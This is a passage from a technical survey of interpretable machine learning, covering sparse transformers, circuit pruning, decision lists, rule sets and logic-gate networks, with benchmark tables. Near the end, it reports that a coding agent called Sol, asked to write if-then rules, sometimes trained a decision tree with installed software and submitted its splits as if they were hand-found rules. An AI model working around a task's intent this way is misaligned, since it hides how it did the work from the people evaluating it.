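1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Its diagram needs four nodes, one for A, two for B and one for C:

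- If A and B are both 1, the output is 1.
- If A and B are both 0, the output is 0.
- If they differ, the output is NOT C.

Rounding the weights to 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold to 1 changes none of these outputs. The neuron computes the majority of A, B and NOT C, which is hard to see from its original weights.

The size of a diagram depends on how many different running totals it must distinguish. With real weights, almost every combination of inputs can produce its own total, and the best general bound for n inputs grows like 2^(n/2). With whole-number weights, many combinations share a total, so their paths merge and the bound is proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. For weights of −1 and +1, W is at most about 2n, so the diagram grows no faster than the square of the number of inputs. A majority of 50 inputs takes 650 nodes, because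 each node records only how many inputs have been 1 so far.

Shi, Shih and colleagues show the effect of weight precision with a single neuron that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 black or white pixels. Its accuracy was about 97.8% with weights rounded to one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams compiled from the neuron grew exponentially with each further digit, and at five digits all ten attempts to compile one ran out of memory.

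Compiling a whole network is harder. The program connects the neurons' circuits and merges them, gate by gate, into a single diagram of a more general type. This diagram can grow exponentially even if every neuron is small. For a small image network that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy, the exact diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. The neurons in the network's first layer each took input from a patch of only nine pixels, which kept their circuits small.

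The 5,900 nodes are too many to follow by hand, but a computer can use them to answer exact questions about the network. For one image of a 0, the program found three white pixels that guarantee the network classifies it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. The researchers then set those 253 pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also compared two networks trained to tell 1s from 2s, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all possible images, the minimum number of pixel changes needed to flip the answer was 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second.

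The diagram also shows which pixels the network ignores. For a threshold neuron with arbitrary weights, determining whether an input can affect the output is NP-hard in general, though it is quick once the diagram has been built. For an AND neuron with 0/1 weights, a reader can tell from that input's weight.

### Ternary networks as logic

A more ambitious plan, debated on an online forum, starts with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward. Most of its weights would be 0, and the rest −1 or +1. After training, a program would replace each neuron's addition with a circuit that counts bits, and its activation with a circuit that compares the count with a threshold. Standard software for simplifying logic would then shrink the resulting circuit. If the state also consists of bits, the network becomes a finite state machine, which moves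 between a fixed set of states by exact rules.

The proposer expected the objection that such networks would be less accurate than transformers, and replied that people prefer transformers mainly because they are easier to train on current hardware, and that large recurrent networks and ternary transformers were making progress. Another participant pointed out that gradient descent works poorly with discrete weights, so people usually train with real numbers and round later, in stages or layer by layer.

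One critic expected a coarser network to need many more neurons to match the best models, and doubted it would be easier to interpret. Coarse values also leave less room to store several features together without interference. The proposer answered that zero weights disappear, so simplification might leave fewer gates than the number of weights suggests. A third participant thought the network might need 10,000 times as many weights and saw this as a strength, because each weight would do less and be easier to label. These were guesses, and the proposer hoped to have data within months.

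The proposer conceded that the result might look like a huge mess of gates. SAT solvers could still check its properties, and simplification might break it into modules that people could study one at a time. The proposer based the hope for modules on what they called vague intuition.

Gates are also a poor final form for a neuron with many inputs, because they are hard to read. Counting the ones among 100 bits takes roughly 500 two-input gates, before any comparison with a threshold. "At least 60 of these 100" is much easier to read, so the translation helps a SAT solver more than a person. A neuron with three surviving inputs would avoid this problem, but how many inputs survive depends on sparsity rather than on the weights being ternary.

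### Language models with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made sparsity the main restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, starting with all of them and gradually lowering the limit to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The gradual start may well matter. When Elser and Lal cut every neuron to three weights after each step, gradient descent could not even fit the training data.

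To see whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a task circuit, the part of the network that is enough to do the task. A pruning program removed as many parts as it could, by freezing each one at its average value, without making the remaining network perform too poorly. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

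Task circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit from the network badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node here is a neuron or one of the channels through which components read and write. The circuit works in two steps:

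1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Its sign determines which mark the model writes.

This is close to a readable program, although no one gave the neurons their operations in advance. But the description covers only one task. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Some of these neurons and channels also respond to other things in ordinary code.

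The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent roughly a day interpreting each by hand. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head compares this average with a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, one open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two open brackets in twenty tokens also give 0.1, so a long nested list looks like a short flat one.

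Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, both before and after pruning. Similarly capable dense models failed on them too. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could also make the model close two brackets. Correctly predicting new mistakes supports a description much more strongly than fitting the behaviour it came from.

The same circuit shows problems that sparsity doesn't solve. The average has an ordinary name, but the information is in its size, so a reader must know the threshold and the remaining real-valued weights to predict the effect of a value of 0.1. Gao and colleagues list such graded features among the limits of their method, along with concepts that remain spread over several nodes. The circuit's channels also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components omitted from the simplified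 account have another 1,217.

### Small circuits that work differently from the model

A pruned circuit may also do its task differently from the full network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models do. Drori then tested whether the circuits could be trusted.

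Choosing which parts of a network to delete is a form of training, and it can create a behaviour that the network did not have. In one test, pruning was used to find a circuit for a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same phrase with a female name. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

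Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In every example used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name gave the same answers. The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it was mostly following the first name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting 77 circuits got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong because they used the second name instead.

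Individual nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. Pruning the parts that feed a node changes its inputs, so its activity in the pruned model can be a poor guide to its activity in the full one.

Drori set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would also have been bigger, with around 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". One commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary switches back on whichever combination of deleted parts does the most harm. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

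The formula of a network with 0/1 weights and named operations doesn't have this weakness, because it matches the whole network exactly.

### Describing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights instead of task circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one nonzero weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then examines those places and writes short Python tests for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

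A test must be neither too narrow nor too broad. If removing the weight raises the model's error by 100 units, restoring it only where the test is true must undo at least 75 of them, and restoring it only where the test is false must undo at most 25. The test must also be true at no more than half of all positions, and it must work on text that the language model was not given when it wrote the test.

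The summary of the paper states that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have one short description that passes. The detailed results depend on how strict the check is, and none of the checks gives exactly that range:

| Model | Passes on one new sample of text | Passes reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
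| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens under the stricter check, so luck explains more of the dense models' successes than of the sparse models'. The percentages are less reliable, because they shift by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the tests, but the order of the four models stays the same.

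Looking at weights can reveal more than looking at neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights matter for different kinds of number, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another weight, from the circuit for closing strings, seems meaningless if the test includes only the current token. It has a clear description if the test also includes the previous eight tokens, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Some weights that failed these simple tests may therefore have a meaning that the tests can't express.

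Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a successful test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. The weight might raise one word's probability, lower another's or cancel a different weight. In an AND neuron, a weight of 1 always makes its input a necessary condition, and the reader knows this without testing any text.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

Signals can also be sparse. Leo Gao's *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that have few connections. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections, but training such models takes a lot of compute.

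Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept ordinary dense weights but limited how many neurons are active. Each of their model's five layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active pass on a value for each token. They measured readability by having a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in other texts. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

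The circuits are small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and only one example needed more than 50. Going from 64 active neurons to eight while keeping the same loss required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

These neurons have meanings that people can describe, but each still combines 256 inputs using its own real-valued weights. Those weights are no easier to read than before, so people label the neurons by observing their behavior. Some of the benefit may not need special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models already give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate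 networks trained to split a model's activity into features.

### How hard should the restriction be?

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. The figure came up in an argument under the LessWrong forum post *why not just train for interpretability*, which compares designing a readable architecture to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. The post argues that a trained network reflects how the world divides into parts, and that a designer who guesses those parts wrongly gets a mess, with little indication of what to change.

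One commenter argued that a light restriction leaves the network about as messy as before, while a heavy one makes the model much less capable by removing the flexibility that makes neural networks work. The commenter still thought that careful experiments might find a useful level in between. They also argued that a restriction hurts only if it conflicts with the real structure of the problem, and that a restriction that matches it should make the network both more readable and more capable.

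A limit of three inputs per neuron matched Elser and Lal's hidden circuits, whose gates had at most three inputs. Nobody knows whether language has a structure of that kind. A biologist in the discussion, who had trained a DNA model to be readable, expected one neuron for each of two well-known sequence patterns. The model learned the patterns well but split them across groups of neurons, with each neuron active at one position in a pattern.

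Gao, who posts as leogao, objected that the post requires too much knowledge in advance. Sparse autoencoders make the crude assumption that features are rarely active, yet the features they find are more meaningful than individual neurons. Adding the assumption that features have few connections made the circuits even simpler. If crude assumptions help, researchers can add restrictions one at a time and keep the ones that help.

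His own experiments also show that the tradeoff between capability and readability depends on model size as well as sparsity. Making a model sparser at a fixed size made it more readable but less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because each neuron then had fewer connections and training had more freedom in choosing them. But Barez and colleagues report that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult in late 2026.

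Gao called the 100 to 1,000-fold figure for extra compute "quite pessimistic", since his team had focused on making the method work and put little effort into efficiency. He thought sparse training would probably never match the best ordinary methods but could come much closer. He estimated that a factor of 100 is about one generation of GPT models, and argued that a readable GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence, even if it came without instructions for building or scaling them up.

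Gao and colleagues also tried to get some of that value without replacing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

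## How do these networks compare with decision lists and rule sets?

Decision lists and rule sets were readable long before anyone built readable networks, so a network with 0/1 weights and named operations has to offer something they don't. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the decision list, an ordered list of rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. Each rule has a clause and an answer of 0 or 1, and the last rule, the default, always applies. Rivest suggests thinking of a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions listed first.

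### What a list can express

Rivest classified decision lists by k, the largest number of conditions in any one rule. Any function with a DNF of at most k conditions per clause also has a decision list with at most k conditions per rule, because each clause can become a rule with the answer 1, and the default is 0.

The same holds for conjunctive normal form (CNF), which joins ORs with AND instead of joining ANDs with OR. The negation of a CNF is a DNF with the same k, so one can write the list for the negation and swap its 0 and 1 outputs. This helps with Payani and Fekri's formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND …, which is unmanageably long as a DNF. With 40 inputs, the list needs only 20 rules of the form "if NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂, then 0" and a default of 1.

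Lists can also express functions that need long clauses in both forms. Rivest's proof of this contained a false step, but Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, proved a stronger result. Their function equals x₁, except that it flips when all the other inputs are 1. One list for it is:

1. If x₁ AND NOT x₂, then 1 (and the same for x₁ with each of the other inputs).
2. If x₁, then 0.
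3. If NOT x₂, then 0 (and the same for each of the other inputs).
4. Otherwise, 1.

No rule has more than two conditions. But a DNF for the same function needs a clause that includes every input, because the output is 1 when x₁ is 0 and all the other inputs are 1, and flipping any single input makes it 0. A similar argument applies to CNF.

Lists are also easy to learn if their length doesn't matter. With 100 inputs, there are about 20,000 clauses with at most two conditions. A program can search for a clause that is true for at least one training example and only for examples with the same answer. It makes this clause the next rule, sets those examples aside and repeats. If any list of such clauses fits the data, the program can always find a next rule, because the first rule in that list that applies to at least one remaining example meets these requirements.

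Pitt and Valiant showed that finding an OR of two ANDs that fits the data is NP-hard. But every OR of two ANDs can be written as a decision list with two conditions per rule, so this procedure quickly finds a fitting list whenever such an OR exists. Rivest calls it somewhat surprising that a larger class of functions can be easier to learn. However, the list may be much longer than the OR of two ANDs.

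### One list, three ways

Take the list "if x₁ then 1, else if x₂ then 0, else if x₃ then 1, else 0". As a formula, it is

x₁ OR (NOT x₂ AND x₃)

and a single threshold neuron can also compute it, by outputting 1 when 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ is greater than 0:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Rule that applies | 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | default | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | third | 1 | 1 |
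| 0 | 1 | 0 | second | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | first | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | first | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | first | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | first | 3 | 1 |

The neuron's weights encode the order of the rules. In a longer list whose answers alternate between 1 and 0, each rule has to overrule all the later rules with the opposite answer, even if they are all true. Weights that double from the last rule to the first always work, but smaller weights do too. The smallest whole-number weights, starting from the last rule, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two, so the example could use 2, 1 and 1. These weights still grow exponentially, and in a list of 20 rules the first weight is 6,765. Threshold neurons in general can have weights exponential in the number of inputs, according to *On Neural Networks with Minimal Weights* (1996).

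A threshold neuron with 0/1 weights can't represent even the three-rule list, because it gives every included input the same influence. In the list, x₁ is enough by itself, but x₃ is not enough if x₂ is true. Feeding the neuron several copies of an input overcomes this limit, as in Wright's coat example, but a list of 20 rules would need 17,710 copies.

Nested AND and OR neurons hold the same list easily. A rule with the answer 1 becomes an OR of its condition with the rest of the list, and a rule with the answer 0 becomes an AND of its negated condition with the rest:

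x₁ OR (NOT x₂ AND (x₃ OR (NOT x₄ AND …)))

Twenty alternating rules take 19 two-input neurons, with every weight 0 or 1. Each input appears only once in the formula. *Decision Lists and Related Boolean Functions* (Eiter, Ibaraki and Makino, 1998) connects lists with one condition per rule to such "read-once" formulas and to threshold functions.

### What the reader has to do

A reader of a decision list can stop at the first rule that applies. If each condition in the alternating list is true half the time, independently of the others, the reader checks fewer than two rules on average, no matter how long the list is.

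However, later rules in a list are hard to read by themselves. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken) shows the start of a list for a heart disease dataset. Its third rule predicts "no" if resting blood pressure is below 151, a measurement called ST depression is below 2.65 and a test called Thal is normal. A 50-year-old woman without chest pain can meet all three conditions and still get a "yes", because the second rule predicts "yes" for women of about that age without chest pain. The third rule applies only if the first two don't, and a twentieth rule would apply only if the previous 19 didn't.

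In an unordered rule set, a reader can check each clause on its own. One true clause proves that the answer is 1, but the reader has to check every clause to confirm a 0. If rules can support different classes, the model also needs a way to settle conflicts. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes a classifier that can either use only the rule with the highest score or add up the scores of all the rules for each class. The first option lets a reader point to one rule as the reason for an answer.

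To read a network, the reader substitutes each neuron's formula into the next. For the nested network above, this is no harder than reading the list. Starting from the output, the reader sees that the OR is true if x₁ is true, and moves on to x₂ only if x₁ is false. Reading gets harder when a neuron combines several others with long formulas, because the reader has to work out or look up each formula.

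### Searching for a list or training one

CORELS, the program that found Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, looks for a list that is accurate and short. It minimises the share of training examples that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples.

Trying every list is impractical, since 100 candidate clauses can fill five places in about 9 billion ways. CORELS instead builds lists from the top. Later rules can't correct an example that the first few rules have misclassified, so if the errors and penalties from those first rules already exceed the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS can discard every list that begins with them. If the search finishes, the resulting list is provably the best one that the candidate clauses allow. But someone has to divide numerical features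 into ranges beforehand, and the search is practical only for small datasets.

NeuRules, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses gradient descent to learn the ranges, the rules and their order together. Each rule has its own range for each feature. During training, the condition a < x < b has the value

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

where the temperature t controls how gradual the edges are. For a range from 0 to 1 and x = 0.1, just inside the edge, the value is 0.62 at the starting temperature of 0.2 and 0.88 at the final temperature of 0.05.

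Each condition also has a weight, and a weight of 0 removes it from the rule. A strict AND would leave no gradient for removing a false condition, so NeuRules lets a small amount through, and training can then shrink that condition's weight. Without this change, the average F1 score fell by about 0.33. The finished rule keeps every condition whose weight is above 0, so the weights act as 0/1 weights.

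Each rule also has a priority. Early in training, several rules contribute to an answer, but by the end the applicable rule with the highest priority determines it almost entirely. Fixing the priorities in advance lowered the average F1 by 0.05.

Xu and colleagues tested NeuRules on 22 datasets with two classes, from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Each method could use ten rules:

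| Method | Average F1 | Median conditions per rule | Mean conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 0.79 | 4 | 7.9 |
| RL-Net, a neural list with a fixed order | 0.77 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Classy, a greedy list learner | 0.76 | 3 | 2.9 |
| RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995 | 0.73 | 2 | 1.9 |
| CORELS | 0.63 | 2 | 1.8 |

The Rule-based Representation Learner averaged 0.75. NeuRules had its clearest win on the Ring dataset, whose 20 features are all continuous, scoring 0.92 when the next best method scored 0.83. It was also best or tied for best on five of six datasets with more than two classes.

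However, the same number of rules can take more or less reading. Ten NeuRules rules contain about 79 conditions on average, compared with about 29 for ten Classy rules, although a few very long rules account for much of the difference. For a reader who cares about total length, NeuRules' lead of 0.03 may not justify the extra conditions.

The CORELS score is probably weak evidence about short lists. In the malware dataset TuanDromd, 80% of the examples belong to one class, and CORELS classified only 20% correctly. A list that always predicted the larger class would have been right 80% of the time, so something must have gone wrong in this run. Xu and colleagues also capped the search at 10,000 iterations, which may have stopped it before proving that a list was the best. On seven datasets, CORELS produced no result within 24 hours.

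### Splitting a neuron into clauses

In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) train a layer of soft ANDs followed by a layer of soft ORs, then convert the network into a rule set. The network's inputs are −1 for false and +1 for true. An AND neuron outputs true when its weighted sum exceeds the sum of its weights' absolute values minus the largest absolute value.

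One of their examples has the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The sizes add up to 18, so the sum must exceed 12. If every input matches the sign of its weight, the sum is 18. A mismatch on one of the small weights lowers it to 14, which is still enough, but two such mismatches lower it to 10. A mismatch on a large weight lowers it to 6. The neuron therefore computes

NOT a₁ AND NOT a₅ AND (at least two of: NOT a₂, NOT a₃, a₄)

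The usual conversion keeps every weight above a cut-off and drops the rest, but no cut-off gives the right function for this neuron. The neuron is true for four of the 32 input combinations. Keeping all five weights gives an AND that is true for one combination, and keeping only the two large weights gives an AND that is true for eight.

Baugh and colleagues instead split the neuron into three ANDs, each leaving out one of the small conditions. An OR of the three matches the neuron exactly. In general, an AND may leave out any group of conditions whose weights add up to less than half the largest weight. The bracket in the formula is a majority of three, so a network with majority neurons could store it without splitting.

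Splitting lost less accuracy than the cut-off on nine of ten datasets. On a mushroom dataset, the loss in F1 fell from 0.316 to 0.029. The exception was Covertype, where the loss rose from 0.036 to 0.043. Some loss remains because splitting doesn't work for the OR neurons, which receive graded values rather than exact +1s and −1s. The time to split a neuron also grows exponentially with the number of inputs it uses.

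The resulting rule sets are small. On a health dataset labelled CDC, the model had about 28 rules, averaging two conditions each, and an F1 of 0.861. An ordinary decision tree scored 0.871 with 31,394 branches, but a tree that large doesn't represent trees built to be readable. OSDT, a program that searches for small optimal trees, is a fairer comparison. On the Monk dataset, OSDT achieved a perfect score with seven branches, while the rule set scored 0.992 with four rules. On the mushroom data, the two were about the same size, and the rule set scored higher, at 0.971 against 0.893.

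### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a system that prompts a coding model for one rule at a time, written as a short Python function. The model is given up to 100 labelled examples, and CLIPPER tests the rule on all the training data. It then gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules misclassify and prompts for another rule. The finished classifier runs without the language model.

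CLIPPER takes this procedure from SLIPPER, a 1999 program that finds each rule by searching. The result is a weighted rule set rather than a decision list. If a rule covers positive examples with total weight p and negative ones with total weight q, its own weight is approximately

½ ln(p/q)

so a rule that covers three times as much positive as negative weight gets 0.55. To predict the positive class, the rules that apply must together outweigh a default score for the negative class. As with the Rule-based Representation Learner, the reader has to add up weights to get the answer.

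Kumar and colleagues tested the system on tables about subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. In one version, the model also received "hints", which list the best single condition for each feature. The figures are average error rates in percent:

| Method | 250 examples, eight datasets | 1,200 examples, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with hints | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIPPER without hints | 22.6 | 22.5 |
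| SLIPPER | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| CORELS | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| Greedy rule list | 25.1 | 24.2 |
| TAO, a single decision tree | 25.0 | 22.3 |
| RuleFit, rules plus a linear model | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Boosted stumps, a weighted sum of one-condition rules | 22.4 | 21.7 |

CLIPPER with hints beat the decision lists and the single tree, but RuleFit and the boosted stumps did about as well as it did. CLIPPER kept more rules than SLIPPER, averaging 16 against 9 when both had 2,000 examples. CORELS did much better here than in Xu and colleagues' comparison, coming within about two percentage points of the leaders, even though its search had the same cap.

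Some of CLIPPER's success comes from information about what the columns mean. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless labels, its error with 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. CLIPPER's advantage was larger on five text datasets, where its error with 750 examples was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best tree method. SLIPPER's input was limited to which words each text contained, but CLIPPER's error was still only 16.4% with the same input.

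Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents and told them to submit a short series of if-then rules. In ten of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol installed existing machine-learning software. In one of these, it trained a decision tree and copied out the splits as rules. When the researchers explicitly banned such methods, Sol's error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The submitted rules were readable with or without the ban, but a reader could not tell from them how Sol had found them.

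### When depth is worth reading

Extra layers help most when several later neurons use the same intermediate result. XOR is a simple case. Rivest writes the XOR of k inputs as a list of 2^(k−1) rules, as many as a DNF has clauses. For ten inputs, that is 512 rules, while a chain of two-input XOR neurons needs only nine neurons.

The same chain takes more neurons if only AND, OR and NOT are available, but it stays short because each result can be used twice. If s is the XOR of the inputs so far and x is the next input, the next step is (s AND NOT x) OR (x AND NOT s). Writing s out in full in both places would roughly double the length of the formula at every step.

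Binary addition is a more familiar example. At each position, the new carry is the majority of the two digits and the previous carry, and the sum digit is the XOR of the same three values. Adding two eight-digit numbers therefore takes 16 neurons, all with 0/1 weights. The reader learns one pair of operations and applies it eight times, much as in addition on paper.

The final carry alone is easy to write as a decision list. Starting from the leftmost digits, the carry is 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 if both are 0. If they differ, the reader moves one place to the right. But each digit of the sum needs its own list, which must compute a carry again. A direct translation of the whole addition takes more than 200 rules, most with four conditions.

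Giving an intermediate result its own neuron saves repetition only if more than one later neuron uses it, though even with a single use it may make a long formula easier to understand. On the tables that Kumar and colleagues used, the boosted stumps, which never combine two conditions in one rule, matched CLIPPER's 21.7% error with 1,200 examples. On such data, a deep network seems to have few intermediate results worth sharing.

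## How much accuracy is lost?

Networks of named operations are about as accurate as ordinary neural networks on tables whose columns have plain meanings. They exceed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, but use more than 100,000 gates to do so. They are far less accurate than ordinary networks on photographs, and there are few comparisons on language. A high score supports the case for readable networks only if a person could read the network that achieved it.

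### Tables of named features

Yue and Jha tested their readable version of the logic-gate network on 20 classification datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, credit fraud and customer churn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the largest class. Averaged over the 20 datasets, the logic-gate networks scored 77.9%, ordinary neural networks 76.9% and single decision trees 71.9%. The logic-gate networks beat the ordinary ones on 13 datasets, tied on one and lost on six. Some of the largest differences, with balanced accuracy in percent:

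| Dataset | Logic-gate network | Its parameters | Ordinary network | Its parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 76.2 | 99 | 62.3 | 964 |
| Diabetes | 88.0 | 99 | 78.7 | 568 |
| Heart failure | 68.4 | 111 | 59.7 | 392 |
| Liver disease | 66.5 | 98 | 69.1 | 318 |
| Human activity | 87.1 | 1,100 | 90.8 | 20,400 |
| Letter | 69.1 | 1,300 | 94.7 | 7,900 |

Each gate in a logic-gate network takes three parameters, one for its operation and two for the sources of its inputs, so 100 parameters describe at most 33 gates. A person can read a network of that size, although the last layer still counts votes. Yue and Jha print diagrams of three such networks, for liver disease, heart failure and cirrhosis, each using between five and ten features. All three score above the average of repeated runs on their dataset. The liver network scores 72.5%, compared with an average of 66.5%. Some of that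 may be luck, since the liver test set has only 145 people and the cirrhosis one has 68.

The worst result is on Letter, a dataset for recognising 26 letters from 16 measurements. Tree-based models also did badly there, with 39.7% for the decision tree and 33.6% for a random forest, so Yue and Jha suggest that rules may not suit this dataset. This is weak evidence against rules in general, because their decision tree stored only about 100 numbers, enough for roughly 25 splits, or about one branch per letter. The number of classes may matter more. Only three of the 20 datasets have more than three classes, and the logic-gate networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones on all of them.

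Perreault and colleagues counted rules as well as errors. They compared their network of ANDs and ORs with the Rule-based Representation Learner, whose last layer adds up weighted rules, and with XGBoost, an unreadable sum of many decision trees. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Dataset | AND/OR network | Its rules | Rule-based Representation Learner | Its rules | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
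| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 29 | 95.6 | 39 | 98.2 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 | 87.9 |
| Adult income | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 | 70.5 |
| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94 | 73.9 | 692 | 66.9 |

In the first three rows, models with fewer than ten rules score within a point of the best. The income model has 69 rules with an average of 22.5 conditions each, or more than 1,500 in all, so even this relatively inaccurate model is too long to follow by hand. The Rule-based Representation Learner's ten-point lead over XGBoost on the same data is surprisingly large. It might be because one program computes F1 for a single class and the other averages it over classes.

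On the kidney data, Perreault and colleagues merged the models from five training runs, pruned the result and found four rules that classify all 400 patients correctly. One rule is that anyone with diabetes has chronic kidney disease. This holds for the 400 people in the dataset but not for people in general, and with only four rules to read, a doctor would spot the problem at once. The pruning used all 400 patients, so the perfect score doesn't measure accuracy on new patients. In cross-validation, which tests on patients left out of training, the score was 98.1.

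### Quantities and time series

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (Yue and Jha, 2025) changed the last layer so that the network could predict a number. Each formula in the final logic layer has a real-valued coefficient, and the prediction is the sum of the coefficients of the true formulas. Yue and Jha then applied the classification version to sequences of measurements in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025). The table gives average results on 15 regression datasets and 51 time-series datasets. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

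| Model | Regression, R² | Logic operations | Time series, balanced accuracy | Logic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-gate network | 0.810 | 29,800 | 0.787 | 63,700 |
| Ordinary network | 0.808 | 2.59 million | 0.779 | 13.4 million |
| Random forest | 0.815 | 175,000 | 0.792 | 117,000 |
| Decision tree | 0.777 | 1,550 | 0.723 | 901 |
| XGBoost | 0.852 | 625,000 | – | – |

The operation counts measure how much computation a chip does for one prediction, and they overstate how much a person would have to read to follow the network. They are counts of logic gates, so adding two 16-bit numbers counts as 140 operations. In the earlier classification study, the network for bank customers took 52 steps, or about 1,900 logic operations by the same method.

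The coefficients in the regression networks are easier to interpret than the weights in a classifier's last layer, because the network outputs the sum itself, as in *Rodent*. The difficulty is again length. One printed network, for a dataset about yachts, uses only three of the six features and reaches an R² of 0.997, slightly below XGBoost's average of 0.998 on the same data.

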